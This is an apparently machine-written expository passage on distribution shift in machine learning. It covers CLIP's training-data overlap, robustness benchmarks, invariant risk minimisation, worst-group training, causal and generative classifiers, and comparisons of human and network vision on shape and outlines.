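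In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed training pictures that resembled test pictures, even if they weren't duplicates. They started with about 200 million web pictures and added the ImageNet training set. For each picture in a test collection of sketches, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every web picture that resembled the sketch more closely. This removed 8.3 million pictures and left training data no closer to the sketches than ImageNet's. When CLIP was trained on the remaining data, its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ImageNet would score about 14% on the sketches, so the similar pictures account for about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead.

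*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that removed a whole group of styles from the training data. The researchers labelled thousands of pictures by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, then trained classifiers to sort the rest. This gave them 57 million pictures that were almost all photographs. A CLIP model trained on these scored 17.8% on renditions, compared with 39.6% for one trained on an equally large random sample of web pictures. Its accuracy on photographs was slightly higher, at 39.7% compared with 37.0%. The random sample also contained many ambiguous pictures, but a further test suggests that the renditions made the difference. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%.

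The two results differ because the 2023 experiment left most drawings in the training data. If a sketch of a dog is deleted, a network can still learn from sketches of cats how sketches differ from photographs. The later study found that about 11 million renditions remained in one version of the 2023 experiment's training data. CLIP therefore needs training examples in a style similar to the test pictures, but they don't have to closely match each picture.

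In a third case, between these two, the training data contain many styles but not the one in the test. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on photographs mixed with clip art, infographics, paintings, doodles and sketches, keeping the amount of data similar. They then tested all the models on recognising sketches of the same set of objects.

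| Training pictures | Accuracy on the sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| All styles, with sketches only of other objects that were also possible answers | 28.1% |
| All styles, with sketches only of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| All styles, with sketches that included the tested objects | 44.3% |

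The four other styles closed less than half of the gap between 19.5% and 44.3%. When doodles were the missing style, even varied training data did not help. Adding some sketches made the model slightly worse, and Kempf and colleagues suggest that it had learned a new shortcut, that a sketch always shows one of the objects sketched in the training data. Accuracy rose when those objects were removed from the possible answers, which supports this explanation. Extra variety can therefore introduce a shortcut if it covers only part of the new condition.

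How a model trains on varied data matters too. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) compares two ways of training a robot-control model on the same artificially altered pictures. Both versions completed about 82% of tasks under the original conditions. When the scene looked different, the version trained only to imitate recorded movements completed 38.2%, while the version whose training was designed to suppress details specific to one setting completed 69.1%.

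### Newer tests of vision-language models

Web-scale training has made some older tests of robustness less useful. ImageNet-C, for example, adds distortions such as blur and noise to photographs, but the web already contains many blurred and noisy pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions for *LAION-C* that are rare online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. These were much harder for most models, but the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people who took the same test in a laboratory. Broad training can therefore produce skills that carry over to distortions that were probably not in the training data.

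Vision-language models combine pictures with text, and many can answer questions about a picture. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of them on pictures altered in 133 ways. In the main comparison, nine models scored 85% to 91% on one set of questions when the pictures were clean. Most mild distortions lowered a model's score by one percentage point or less, but the worst distortion lowered each model's score by 26 to 34 points. Removing the picture lowered scores by 44 to 51 points, so the worst distortion took away more than half of the benefit of having a picture.

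How bad a distortion looked was a poor predictor of its effect. Severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 severe distortions did, although it can also change the correct answer to questions about position.

Changes in what a picture contains can also cause errors. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on pictures that included objects with a misleading word attached, such as a cat with the label "dog". SigLIP2, a newer model of the same general type as CLIP, did best in nearly all the tests. Versions of CLIP with extra training against adversarial attacks identified only 32% of the mislabelled objects correctly, fewer than ordinary CLIP. Text in a web picture often names what the picture shows, so training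 on more web pictures may strengthen a model's reliance on text instead of removing it.

CLIP also scored only 38% on a set of animal pictures generated from descriptions, but an algorithm had repeatedly revised those descriptions to make a classifier fail.

### A stress test that searches for hard pictures

Selection also affects the large falls in accuracy that Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, reported in November 2026. They wanted pictures that differ visibly from those in a standard test without changing the style or the correct answer. For image classification, their system works as follows:

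1. It starts with a simple caption, such as "a photo of a dragonfly".
2. A language model writes ten variations. Each one adds another thing to the scene, changes how the dragonfly looks or changes the setting.
3. A second language model measures how improbable the wording of each caption is, and the system discards those above a fixed limit.
4. An image generator turns the remaining captions into pictures, and an object detector rejects any picture in which it can't find a dragonfly.
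5. A relatively weak model, called the surrogate, classifies the pictures. The system keeps the caption of the picture on which the surrogate did worst, and adds to that caption in the next round.

After three rounds, the picture might show a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup, with tiny planets circling it and a blurred pond behind. Accuracy fell by about 45% in image classification and about 23% in answering questions about pictures. The models that failed included CLIP, SigLIP and recent question-answering models.

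Dragonflies, teacups and planets are all common in pictures on the web, but pictures that combine the three are rare. A thousand objects, a thousand things to put beside them and a thousand settings make a billion combinations, more than the 400 million pictures in CLIP's training data. No collection can include every scene, so a model has to learn to recognise a dragonfly whatever surrounds it.

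The drops in accuracy don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the system searches for difficult scenes. However, the search used only the surrogate model, ResNet-50 for classification, and stronger models with quite different designs also failed on the resulting pictures. Much of the drop came in the later rounds. In one comparison, four classifiers averaged 77% accuracy after one round, about 50% after two and 24% after three. By the third round, many of the scenes were probably stranger than anything a model would meet in practice.

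When Sivakumar and colleagues generated pictures from the plain captions, accuracy dropped by no more than 1% and sometimes improved, so generated pictures alone don't explain the falls. But an image generator may draw the dragonfly less clearly, or leave it out, when the caption also includes planets and a teacup. Seven people checked 699 generated pictures, and about one in six of those that the detector accepted did not show the object. Choosing the pictures on which the surrogate did worst could raise that share, since a classifier can't recognise an object that isn't there. Wrong labels therefore probably account for some of the fall.

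The experiment also doesn't show how much accuracy people would lose, because the seven people checked what the pictures showed but didn't take the same test as the models. Results on ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs chosen because ResNet-50 gets them wrong, are better evidence. Sivakumar and colleagues report that their classifiers averaged 27% accuracy on it, while Jia and colleagues put human accuracy at about 90%.

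### What coverage cannot supply

Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies of images. With hospital records, a patient's outcome may depend on something nobody wrote down, and adding more varied records doesn't supply that information.

Suppose the invented hospital pools its records with those of a second hospital, which has the same number of high blood test results but treats every patient who has one immediately. A model trained on both sets of records will put the risk after a high result at 46%, although the correct figures are 67% at the first hospital and 25% at the second. Adding records from a hundred more hospitals can't correct this if none of the model's inputs show which hospitals treat patients immediately.

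A dataset also cannot cover conditions that have never occurred. Researchers can sometimes simulate them, as weather researchers do with the equations of motion, but only if they already know which laws will still hold. When a new disease appears, nobody yet has that knowledge or any past cases to learn from. In the autumn of 2019, a model trained on the records of every hospital in the world would have had no data on how blood test results relate to outcomes in COVID-19 patients.

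## Can other training methods make models rely on lasting relations?

Pooling records from several hospitals hides differences in how strong a shortcut is at each one. Suppose patients in beds near the nurses' desk have a 97.5% risk of deterioration at one hospital and 82.5% at another, while patients with a high blood test result have a 77.5% risk at both. A training method that was given each hospital's records separately could favour the blood test, because it indicates the same risk at both.

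Invariant prediction is based on the idea that a relation is more likely to hold in a new environment if it holds across several training environments, especially if it reflects how a cause produces its effect. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that researchers usually shuffle their data before training, which destroys evidence of how the sources differed.

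### Invariant risk minimisation

Their main example has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. In medical terms, X₁ could be the severity of an infection, Y the organ damage it causes, and X₂ a substance that damaged organs release into the blood. Y equals X₁ plus random variation, and X₂ equals Y plus random variation with a variance of 1. The variance of X₁ and the variance of the random part of Y are both σ², which differs between environments. The best linear prediction from both inputs is

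Ŷ = X₁/(σ² + 1) + σ²X₂/(σ² + 1).

The best weight on X₂ is therefore 0.91 where σ² is 10 and 0.95 where it is 20, but only 0.09 where it is 0.1. If a model uses X₁ alone, the best weight is 1 everywhere.

A model trained in the ordinary way on the first two environments relies on X₂ because this keeps its average squared error below 1 in both, compared with 10 and 20 for a model that uses only X₁. In an environment where σ² is 0.1, however, its error is still about 0.9, while the model that uses only X₁ has an error of 0.1. If a faulty machine reported X₂ as a million for every patient, only the model that uses X₁ alone would still work.

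To find such rules automatically, Arjovsky and colleagues divide a model into two parts. The representation Φ turns the inputs into features, and the classifier w turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ as the average error in environment e, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) solves this problem:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

provided that, in every training environment e, no other classifier would achieve a lower error with the same Φ.

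In other words, it looks for features that call for the same classifier everywhere, and among those it picks the ones that predict best. This is hard to compute, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ(dRᵉ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²] over Φ.

The derivative shows how an environment's error would change if all the model's outputs were scaled up or down. A model that relied on the bed would do better with more extreme predictions at the first hospital and milder ones at the second, so it would be penalized at both. λ sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to accuracy.

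The condition is weak when there are few environments. For a linear model, each environment adds one equation that the weights must satisfy. With three hospitals and 100 inputs, the 100 weights must satisfy only three equations, so many rules that use shortcuts still meet the condition.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, with non-linear models, the method can also fail when a new environment differs greatly from the training environments, which is when people need it most. The penalty depends only on the training cases, so a model can keep it close to zero while following the stable features only where nearly all of those cases lie and behaving like an ordinary model everywhere else. If the cases in a new environment lie far enough from the training cases, the model behaves like an ordinary one on almost all of them.

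### Training for the worst-off group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, took a different approach. They divide the training cases into groups, usually one for each combination of shortcut and label, and minimise the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise max_g R_g(θ) over θ,

where R_g(θ) is the average error in group g of a model with weights θ. The method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

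At a hospital where the bed matches the outcome for 90% of patients, a rule based on the bed is wrong for every patient in the two groups where the bed and outcome don't match. A rule based on the blood test is wrong for 22.5% of each group. Ordinary training selects the bed rule because those two groups are small, whereas worst-group training selects the blood test rule.

Sagawa and colleagues tried this on photographs and on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, a model has to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Models can use words such as "never" as a shortcut, because they are more common in contradictions. The table shows accuracy on the worst group in the test data.

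| Collection | How training was limited | Ordinary training | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty on large weights | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |
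| MultiNLI | Standard settings | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, a large network can memorise every training case, including the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. Training error is then close to zero in every group, so worst-group training has almost nothing to improve. A strong penalty or a short training run prevents memorisation, so the network has to lose some accuracy, and with ordinary training the loss falls in the smallest groups. Worst-group training avoids this, but it lowers average accuracy by one to three percentage points when training stops early.

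### What the methods must be told

Worst-group training requires someone to identify the shortcut in advance and record it for every training case, though not for new cases. IRM doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut, but each training case must be labelled with the environment it came from, and the shortcut's strength must differ between environments.

Other methods try to use fewer group labels. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the cases the first got wrong. It usually still relies on group labels to choose its settings. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tested it without any such labels. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 32.9%, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training. On CelebA it was 42.1%, below the 50.5% for ordinary training.

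The training data alone can't show which feature is stable, so no algorithm can entirely remove the need for extra information. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, studies a form of extra information that doesn't require group labels. People or image generators edit training pictures, for example by replacing the background, and a checker confirms that the right label hasn't changed. A model trained on the edited pictures learns not to rely on the background.

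Removing only some of the shortcuts can make a model worse on certain cases. In one version of Alavi's theory, an input that agrees with the outcome a share p of the time gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a blood test is right 85% of the time, the bed 90%, and a doctor's request for an extra scan 80%. Their weights are about 1.7, 2.2 and 1.4. If only the bed is misleading for a patient, the total is 1.7 + 1.4 − 2.2 = 0.9, and the model is right. If editing teaches the model to ignore scan requests, the total falls to −0.5 and the model gets this patient wrong. Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst group never falls as edits cover more shortcuts, provided the edits are correct, but accuracy on other groups can fall.

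In a simulation with noise-free data, a single faulty edit among 1,000, which changed the right answer but kept the old label, eventually reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Penalizing large weights made the model less sensitive to such errors. With automatically generated edits, Alavi's full method improved on ordinary training in five of six standard tests. It did better still when it could choose from a library of edits that researchers already knew were relevant.

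### DomainBed

All the gains so far come from tests with a known shortcut. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) asked whether such methods help on data that nobody has designed around a shortcut. Their test suite, DomainBed, includes seven image collections, each divided into environments such as photographs and sketches, or different camera locations. They trained models on all but one environment and tested them on the one left out. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine training methods, including IRM and group DRO.

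Ordinary training, with a modern network and standard variations of the pictures, did about as well as the best of the other methods or better. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), ordinary training averaged 63.3% across five of the collections, compared with 61.6% for IRM, 60.9% for group DRO and 63.6% for the better of two further methods.

Earlier papers had often reported larger gains, possibly because some researchers chose the settings, such as the size of λ in IRM, that worked best in the test environment. Choosing them this way uses information that nobody would have in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings without that information.

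*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reported similar results for medical data with artificial shortcuts added. The special methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the shortcut was so strong that an ordinary model did worse than chance once the shortcut reversed. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut.

However, DomainBed may not be a fair test of methods for removing shortcuts. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that, apart from a set of coloured digits, DomainBed's collections have no deliberate link between environment and label. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out when a shift can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. Under those conditions, models that are more accurate on familiar data should not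 reliably be more accurate on shifted data. But in most popular collections they are, so a method that removed shortcuts would have little chance to show its benefit there.

This objection limits what DomainBed can show, but it isn't evidence that the methods work. The objection also relies on average accuracy, and Salaudeen and colleagues' separate study of averages found large groups of cases in some of the same collections where the better models did worse. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that tests designed around shortcuts disagree about which method is best, and that some of these tests are not valid.

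### Do causal inputs transfer better?

A simpler option is to give the model only inputs that cause the outcome. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks, using tabular records on health, work, education, benefits and voting. For each task, the researchers used published research to choose inputs that almost certainly affect the outcome, and a wider set that plausibly might. In predicting diabetes, for example, education and past smoking counted as causes. Obesity was in the wider set because treatment for diabetes can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure was in neither set because diabetes raises the risk of it.

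Models that used every input were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new environments. In seven tasks, models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the most common outcome. Five tasks included inputs that are effects of the outcome, and adding even these to the causes improved accuracy in new environments every time. IRM and four related methods never beat an ordinary model trained on the wider set of causal inputs.

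The restricted models had much less information, which explains part of the result. One diabetes model, for example, had only 4 of the 25 inputs. But if causal relations were more stable, these models should at least have lost less accuracy when the environment changed, and in seven tasks they lost significantly more. Reddy and colleagues later found the same pattern when they averaged over several such tasks. The accuracy of a standard method based on decision trees fell from 81.2% to 69.9% when it used only clear causes, and from 85.2% to 77.0% when it used all inputs.

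In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in defence of causal methods. In the three tasks where causal inputs had done worst, they found that many of the inputs labelled causal had changed most in their relation to the outcome. These included race and place of birth in the task of predicting income. For many non-causal inputs, the relation had hardly changed. They conclude that the labels were wrong or that unrecorded factors were involved, so the theory's assumptions did not hold. In their own simulation, the model with all inputs predicted better when nothing changed, but the causal model predicted better when the relation between the non-causal inputs and the outcome reversed.

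Nastl and Hardt had already accepted much of this. They wrote that their results don't contradict the theory, and their own simulations also showed that causal inputs predict better only after a large shift. The dispute is about how often the assumptions hold in practice. On that question, the reply is of little help to a hospital, which would have to choose its inputs before it could see which relations had changed. The best guide Nastl and Hardt had was published research, which did not identify the stable inputs.

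Reddy and colleagues attribute the failure to hidden factors that affect both the inputs and the outcome. For instance, food stamp rules differ between states, but a household's records don't include them. In the invented hospitals, a high blood test result means a 67% risk where doctors wait and 25% where they treat immediately. A method that kept only relations common to both hospitals would have to discard the blood test. Suppose the records also showed how much of the drug each ward orders. A model could use those orders to choose between 67% and 25% because they reveal the ward's treatment policy, even though they don't make any patient ill. Non-causal inputs can help in this way, so Reddy and colleagues recommend learning how relations differ between environments instead of looking only for those that stay the same.

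### Generative classifiers

Ordinary classifiers learn P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns the reverse, p(x | y), which describes the inputs that occur with each label. It then uses Bayes' rule to classify a new case:

P(y | x) = p(x | y)P(y) / Σ_y′ p(x | y′)P(y′).

In the original hospital, 20% of all patients deteriorated. Of those, 80% had a high blood test result, compared with 10% of the other patients. The risk after a high result is (0.8 × 0.2)/(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 67%. An ordinary model would give the same answer with one simple input like this. The two approaches can differ when the input is a picture, because an ordinary classifier can stop learning once a shortcut separates the labels, whereas a generative one has to model the whole picture.

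For pictures, Li, Kumar and Pathak used diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from images. Their procedure for classifying a picture is as follows:

1. Add random noise to the picture.
2. For each possible label, have the network estimate the noise on the assumption that the label is correct.
3. Repeat this with different noise and average the errors.
4. Choose the label with the smallest average error.

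For text, they trained a language model on comments, each preceded by its label. To classify a new comment, they tried every label and chose the one that made the text most probable.

They tested this on five collections and trained all the models from scratch, without any information about the shortcuts. FMoW contains satellite pictures from different regions and years, and CivilComments contains online comments that may be toxic. The table's last two columns give accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon17 and on the worst group for the other collections.

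| Collection | Familiar data, ordinary | Familiar data, generative | Shifted or worst group, ordinary | Shifted or worst group, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better under shift on all five datasets, but the advantage was sometimes small or came with more errors on familiar data. On CelebA, an ordinary classifier trained with equal numbers of each hair colour reached 68.9% accuracy on the worst group, almost the same as the generative one. On CivilComments, accuracy on the worst group rose by 8 points, but the error rate on familiar data more than doubled, from 9.4% to 20.2%. The generative classifiers also scored lower than group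 DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA, though the figures aren't directly comparable because Sagawa and colleagues started from networks that had already learned from other pictures.

Further tests support the explanation that a network trained generatively keeps learning after it has learned the shortcut. On CivilComments, the learning signal from the most common kinds of comment soon vanished in an ordinary classifier but persisted in the generative one. Training an ordinary classifier to predict the text as well as the label did not help, so the benefit came from modelling the text separately for each label. The image generators were much larger than the ordinary classifiers, but size did not explain the results, since enlarging the ordinary classifiers brought no improvement on Waterbirds.

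A simulation showed that the method can fail when the stable feature varies more widely. The shortcut was right 90% of the time. When the stable feature varied only slightly around its typical value for each label, a simple generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 training cases, while logistic regression needed thousands. When the researchers made the stable feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. Generative classifiers favour whichever feature goes with the label most consistently, so in the hospital where the bed is right for 90% of patients and the blood test for 77.5%, even a perfect generative classifier would follow the bed.

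Another obstacle is that a diffusion classifier has to run its network many times for every possible label, which Li, Kumar and Pathak consider impractical at present.

### Which changes each method can handle

The methods protect against different changes, so choosing between them requires some idea of what is likely to change.

| Method | What it needs in advance | Change it can handle | Change that can defeat it |
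|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimisation | The environment each training case came from | A shortcut that varied in training changes again | A shortcut that never varied in training stops working |
| Worst-group training | The shortcut, recorded for every training case | Known groups become more or less common, or the shortcut reverses | A shortcut that nobody listed stops working |
| Training on edited cases | Edits that change a shortcut but not the right answer | An edited shortcut changes in any way | A shortcut that the edits missed stops working |
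| Causal inputs only | The causes of the outcome | Non-causal inputs change in any way | An unrecorded cause changes |
| Generative classifier | Nothing beyond the labels | A shortcut less consistent than the stable feature stops working | A shortcut more consistent than the stable feature stops working |

A generative classifier also suits label shift, such as the hospital's quiet season, because only P(y) needs updating.

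If every hospital in the training data waited before treating patients, none of these methods can work out the risk at a hospital that treats them immediately, because the same blood test result indicates a different risk there. The methods also can't make up for missing examples, such as the strong cyclones that Sun and colleagues removed from FourCastNet's training data.

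## How do human and machine vision fail differently?

People have gaps in their experience too. Researchers need to test people and models on the same cases to find out whether people cope better with unfamiliar conditions. This is hard in a hospital, where a doctor can examine and question the patient while a risk score uses only the record. It is much easier with object recognition, because researchers can show people and networks the same pictures, alter them in controlled ways, and check each answer against a known correct one.

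These experiments test perception, not judgement. A participant looks at a picture and picks one of 10 to 16 categories, but cannot ask why the picture looks strange or what has changed. The results can show which visual cues people and networks use, but not whether a doctor would notice that a risk score had gone out of date.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Two observers can be equally accurate and still make quite different mistakes. Suppose a person and a network each identify 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be right about 64 pictures and both to be wrong about 4, so their results would agree on 68. Error consistency measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this:

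error consistency = (A − E)/(1 − E), with E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Here A is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, E is the share expected by chance, and p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. If the person and the network share 12 of their 20 errors, they agree on 84 pictures, and their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. It would be 1 if they failed on exactly the same pictures and 0 if they shared only the 4 errors expected by chance.

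A person and a network may also both misidentify the same blurred picture of a cat but give different wrong answers. Misclassification agreement therefore measures how often their answers match on the pictures that both get wrong.

### Ranking distortions by how hard people find them

For a model, "out-of-distribution" means unlike its training data. Xu, Dickens and colleagues point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) that people have no defined training distribution. People learn from a lifetime of varied, unrecorded experience, so nobody can say which pictures fall outside it.

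Xu and colleagues instead ranked distortions by how much they reduced people's accuracy. They used existing results for 65 combinations of a type of distortion and its strength. An accuracy of p has log odds of ln(p/(1 − p)), and each combination's score is

Δ = (mean log odds with the distortion − mean log odds without it)/s,

where s is the standard deviation of the log odds for undistorted pictures. In invented figures, suppose people's log odds average 2.9 on clear pictures (95% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.5. A blur that lowers the average to 1.1 (75% correct) then scores (1.1 − 2.9)/0.5 = −3.6. Any other distortion with that score is equally hard for people, however different it looks.

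The pictures fell into four groups by score, from those that people found about as easy as undistorted ones to those on which they could only guess. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of their comparison of models because comparing guesses would reveal little.

The models were usually more accurate than people on clear or lightly distorted pictures, but people were often more accurate under strong blurring. People did not have this advantage under every strong distortion, though their accuracy varied less across types of distortion than the models' did.

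People and models differed more clearly in their errors than in their accuracy. For almost every model, two people's errors coincided more often than a person's and the model's did, even under moderate distortion. No model came close to the level of agreement between people.

The type of model that made the most human-like errors depended on how distorted the pictures were. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. The transformers were nevertheless usually more accurate on clear pictures. Under severe distortion, the transformers' errors were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero for both blur and random noise. Vision-language models, here versions of CLIP and a similar model called BLIP, matched people's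 errors well at both levels.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a moderately distorted image often contains a misleading cue that causes many people to give the same wrong answer. People's errors become less alike as the distortion gets stronger, so the researchers divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other.

Each combination had only four participants, so the agreement between people is uncertain. The scale also doesn't measure how unfamiliar a picture is to a model. A model may do badly on blurred pictures because it relies on fine detail, or because its training data contained few blurred pictures, and a ranking based on human accuracy cannot separate these explanations.

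### When only the overall shape is left

Xu and colleagues' distortions affect several cues at once. Other researchers have tried to isolate overall shape, partly because Geirhos and colleagues had used an image of a cat with an elephant's skin to show that networks rely on texture.

In another early experiment, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested networks on silhouettes. When they disrupted the overall shape, people's accuracy dropped to 28%, but the network kept giving the same labels. York University describes a later study that used "Frankensteins", objects taken apart and reassembled with all the right local features in the wrong places. These confused people but not networks.

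On both tests, the networks did better than people with a change that people would consider drastic. A model that relies little on how parts are arranged will do well when only the arrangement changes, but it should do badly when the arrangement is the only cue left.

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a much larger test of this in the journal *iScience*. They compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. Others were filled with many small objects, which kept the objects' inner details but destroyed the usual outline.

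The networks did worse than people whenever the silhouette was the only cue, and none fully reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions. The test included so many designs that a quirk of one can't explain these results. The training data still could, because networks with different designs often learn from similar collections of photographs.

### Recognising objects from broken outlines

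*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of an outline people and networks need to recognise an object. The researchers replaced the outlines of objects in 12 categories with separate fragments, which were either dots or short line segments that followed the direction of the outline. The number of fragments varied across nine levels, from 12% to 100% of the maximum. Fifty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of visual noise.

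The researchers tested networks in two ways. For 621 networks, they translated their ordinary ImageNet answers into the 12 categories. For all 1,038, they also trained a simple classifier on each network's features, using 120 new fragmented pictures at each level. The second method gave the networks labelled practice on fragmented pictures of the test categories, whereas people had practised only on other categories.

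Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted curves to the results of the people and of the networks that others had already trained. The curves give roughly these accuracies, where guessing would score 8%:

| Share of fragments shown | People | Networks' ordinary answers | Networks with a fitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

With very few fragments, people did no better than networks with a fitted classifier. People outperformed the networks as more of the outline became visible, because they gained far more from each additional fragment. Both people and networks did better with line segments than with dots, so the networks also made some use of the outline's direction.

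GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, came close to human accuracy without a fitted classifier. The researchers had not published the test pictures, so the model had not trained on them. The weakness shared by most image classifiers is therefore not inherent to neural networks.

### Shape, texture and shading

Many tests of shape also remove shading, which helps show an object's three-dimensional form. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing it had made networks look worse than they are.

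The researchers took 3D models of 100 objects in ten categories, viewed each from 12 angles, and covered it with the texture of something else. An elephant might have a butterfly's pattern. One version of each picture kept the shading and shadows, while the other filled the outline with flat texture. They tested 125 students and five networks, including three versions of ResNet-50 trained differently.

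| Observers and cue | Outline only | With shading and shadows |
|---|---|---|
| People, shape | 87% | 92% |
| People, texture | 56% | 58% |
| Networks, shape | 35% | 46% |
| Networks, texture | 27% | 19% |

People knew whether to name the shape or the texture, while each network gave one answer per picture, and the researchers compared that answer with both the shape and the texture. This difference can't explain the gap, because even if every answer that matched the texture had counted as correct, the networks would have scored only about 62% on the outline-only pictures, compared with people's 87% for shape.

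The networks also relied on texture less than is commonly believed. Four of the five matched the shape more often than the texture even without shading, and all five did so with it. This fits Burgert and colleagues' criticism of the original texture experiment. The networks' main problem was that they often recognised neither cue.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) makes a related criticism of tests that set shape against texture. These tests show which cue has more influence, but a network could favour shape and still be poor at recognising it. The paper instead uses pairs of pictures made from the same local textures, with the parts arranged to show different objects. A network succeeds only if it recognises both objects, so it can't rely on the parts alone.

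Cutler and colleagues also compared ordinary viewpoints with unusual ones, such as an object seen from behind. Shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% for unusual viewpoints, but made no significant difference for ordinary ones, where they scored 95% with or without it. Shading improved the networks' accuracy more for ordinary viewpoints (12 percentage points) than for unusual ones (8 points).

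The researchers conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, whereas networks treat it as another surface pattern. The human results alone are weaker evidence for this, because people who already score 95% have little room to improve. The networks had plenty of room to improve from both viewpoints, but shading helped them most where the pictures probably resembled their training data.

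### How training changes the cues a network uses

A network can fail to use shape because it never learned to detect it, or because it gives shape too little weight. To separate these possibilities, Cutler and colleagues took their best network, a vision transformer, and retrained only its final layer on their own shaded pictures, in which texture was no guide to the object. Accuracy on shape rose from 62% to 97.7%. Since the earlier layers had not changed, the network must already have been extracting useful information about shape but relying on a worse cue, as in other cases of shortcut learning.

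On pictures with only an outline, the retrained network scored 83.4%, still slightly below people's 87%. Another version, with all its layers retrained only on ordinary viewpoints, scored 97.2% on outlines seen from unusual viewpoints, compared with 85% for people. But the training and test pictures were of the same 100 computer models, so these scores don't show how well the network would recognise the outline of an elephant it hadn't been trained on.

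More training data also seems to make networks more like people. Lonnqvist and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of 52 models, in which the models trained on the most data made the most human-like errors. In their own experiment, the size of the training set correlated with accuracy on broken outlines at 0.81, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy between networks. The amount of computation per picture correlated at only 0.33, and the type of network mattered less than either. People recognise outlines made of line segments more easily than outlines made of dots, and this advantage was larger in networks with more training data.

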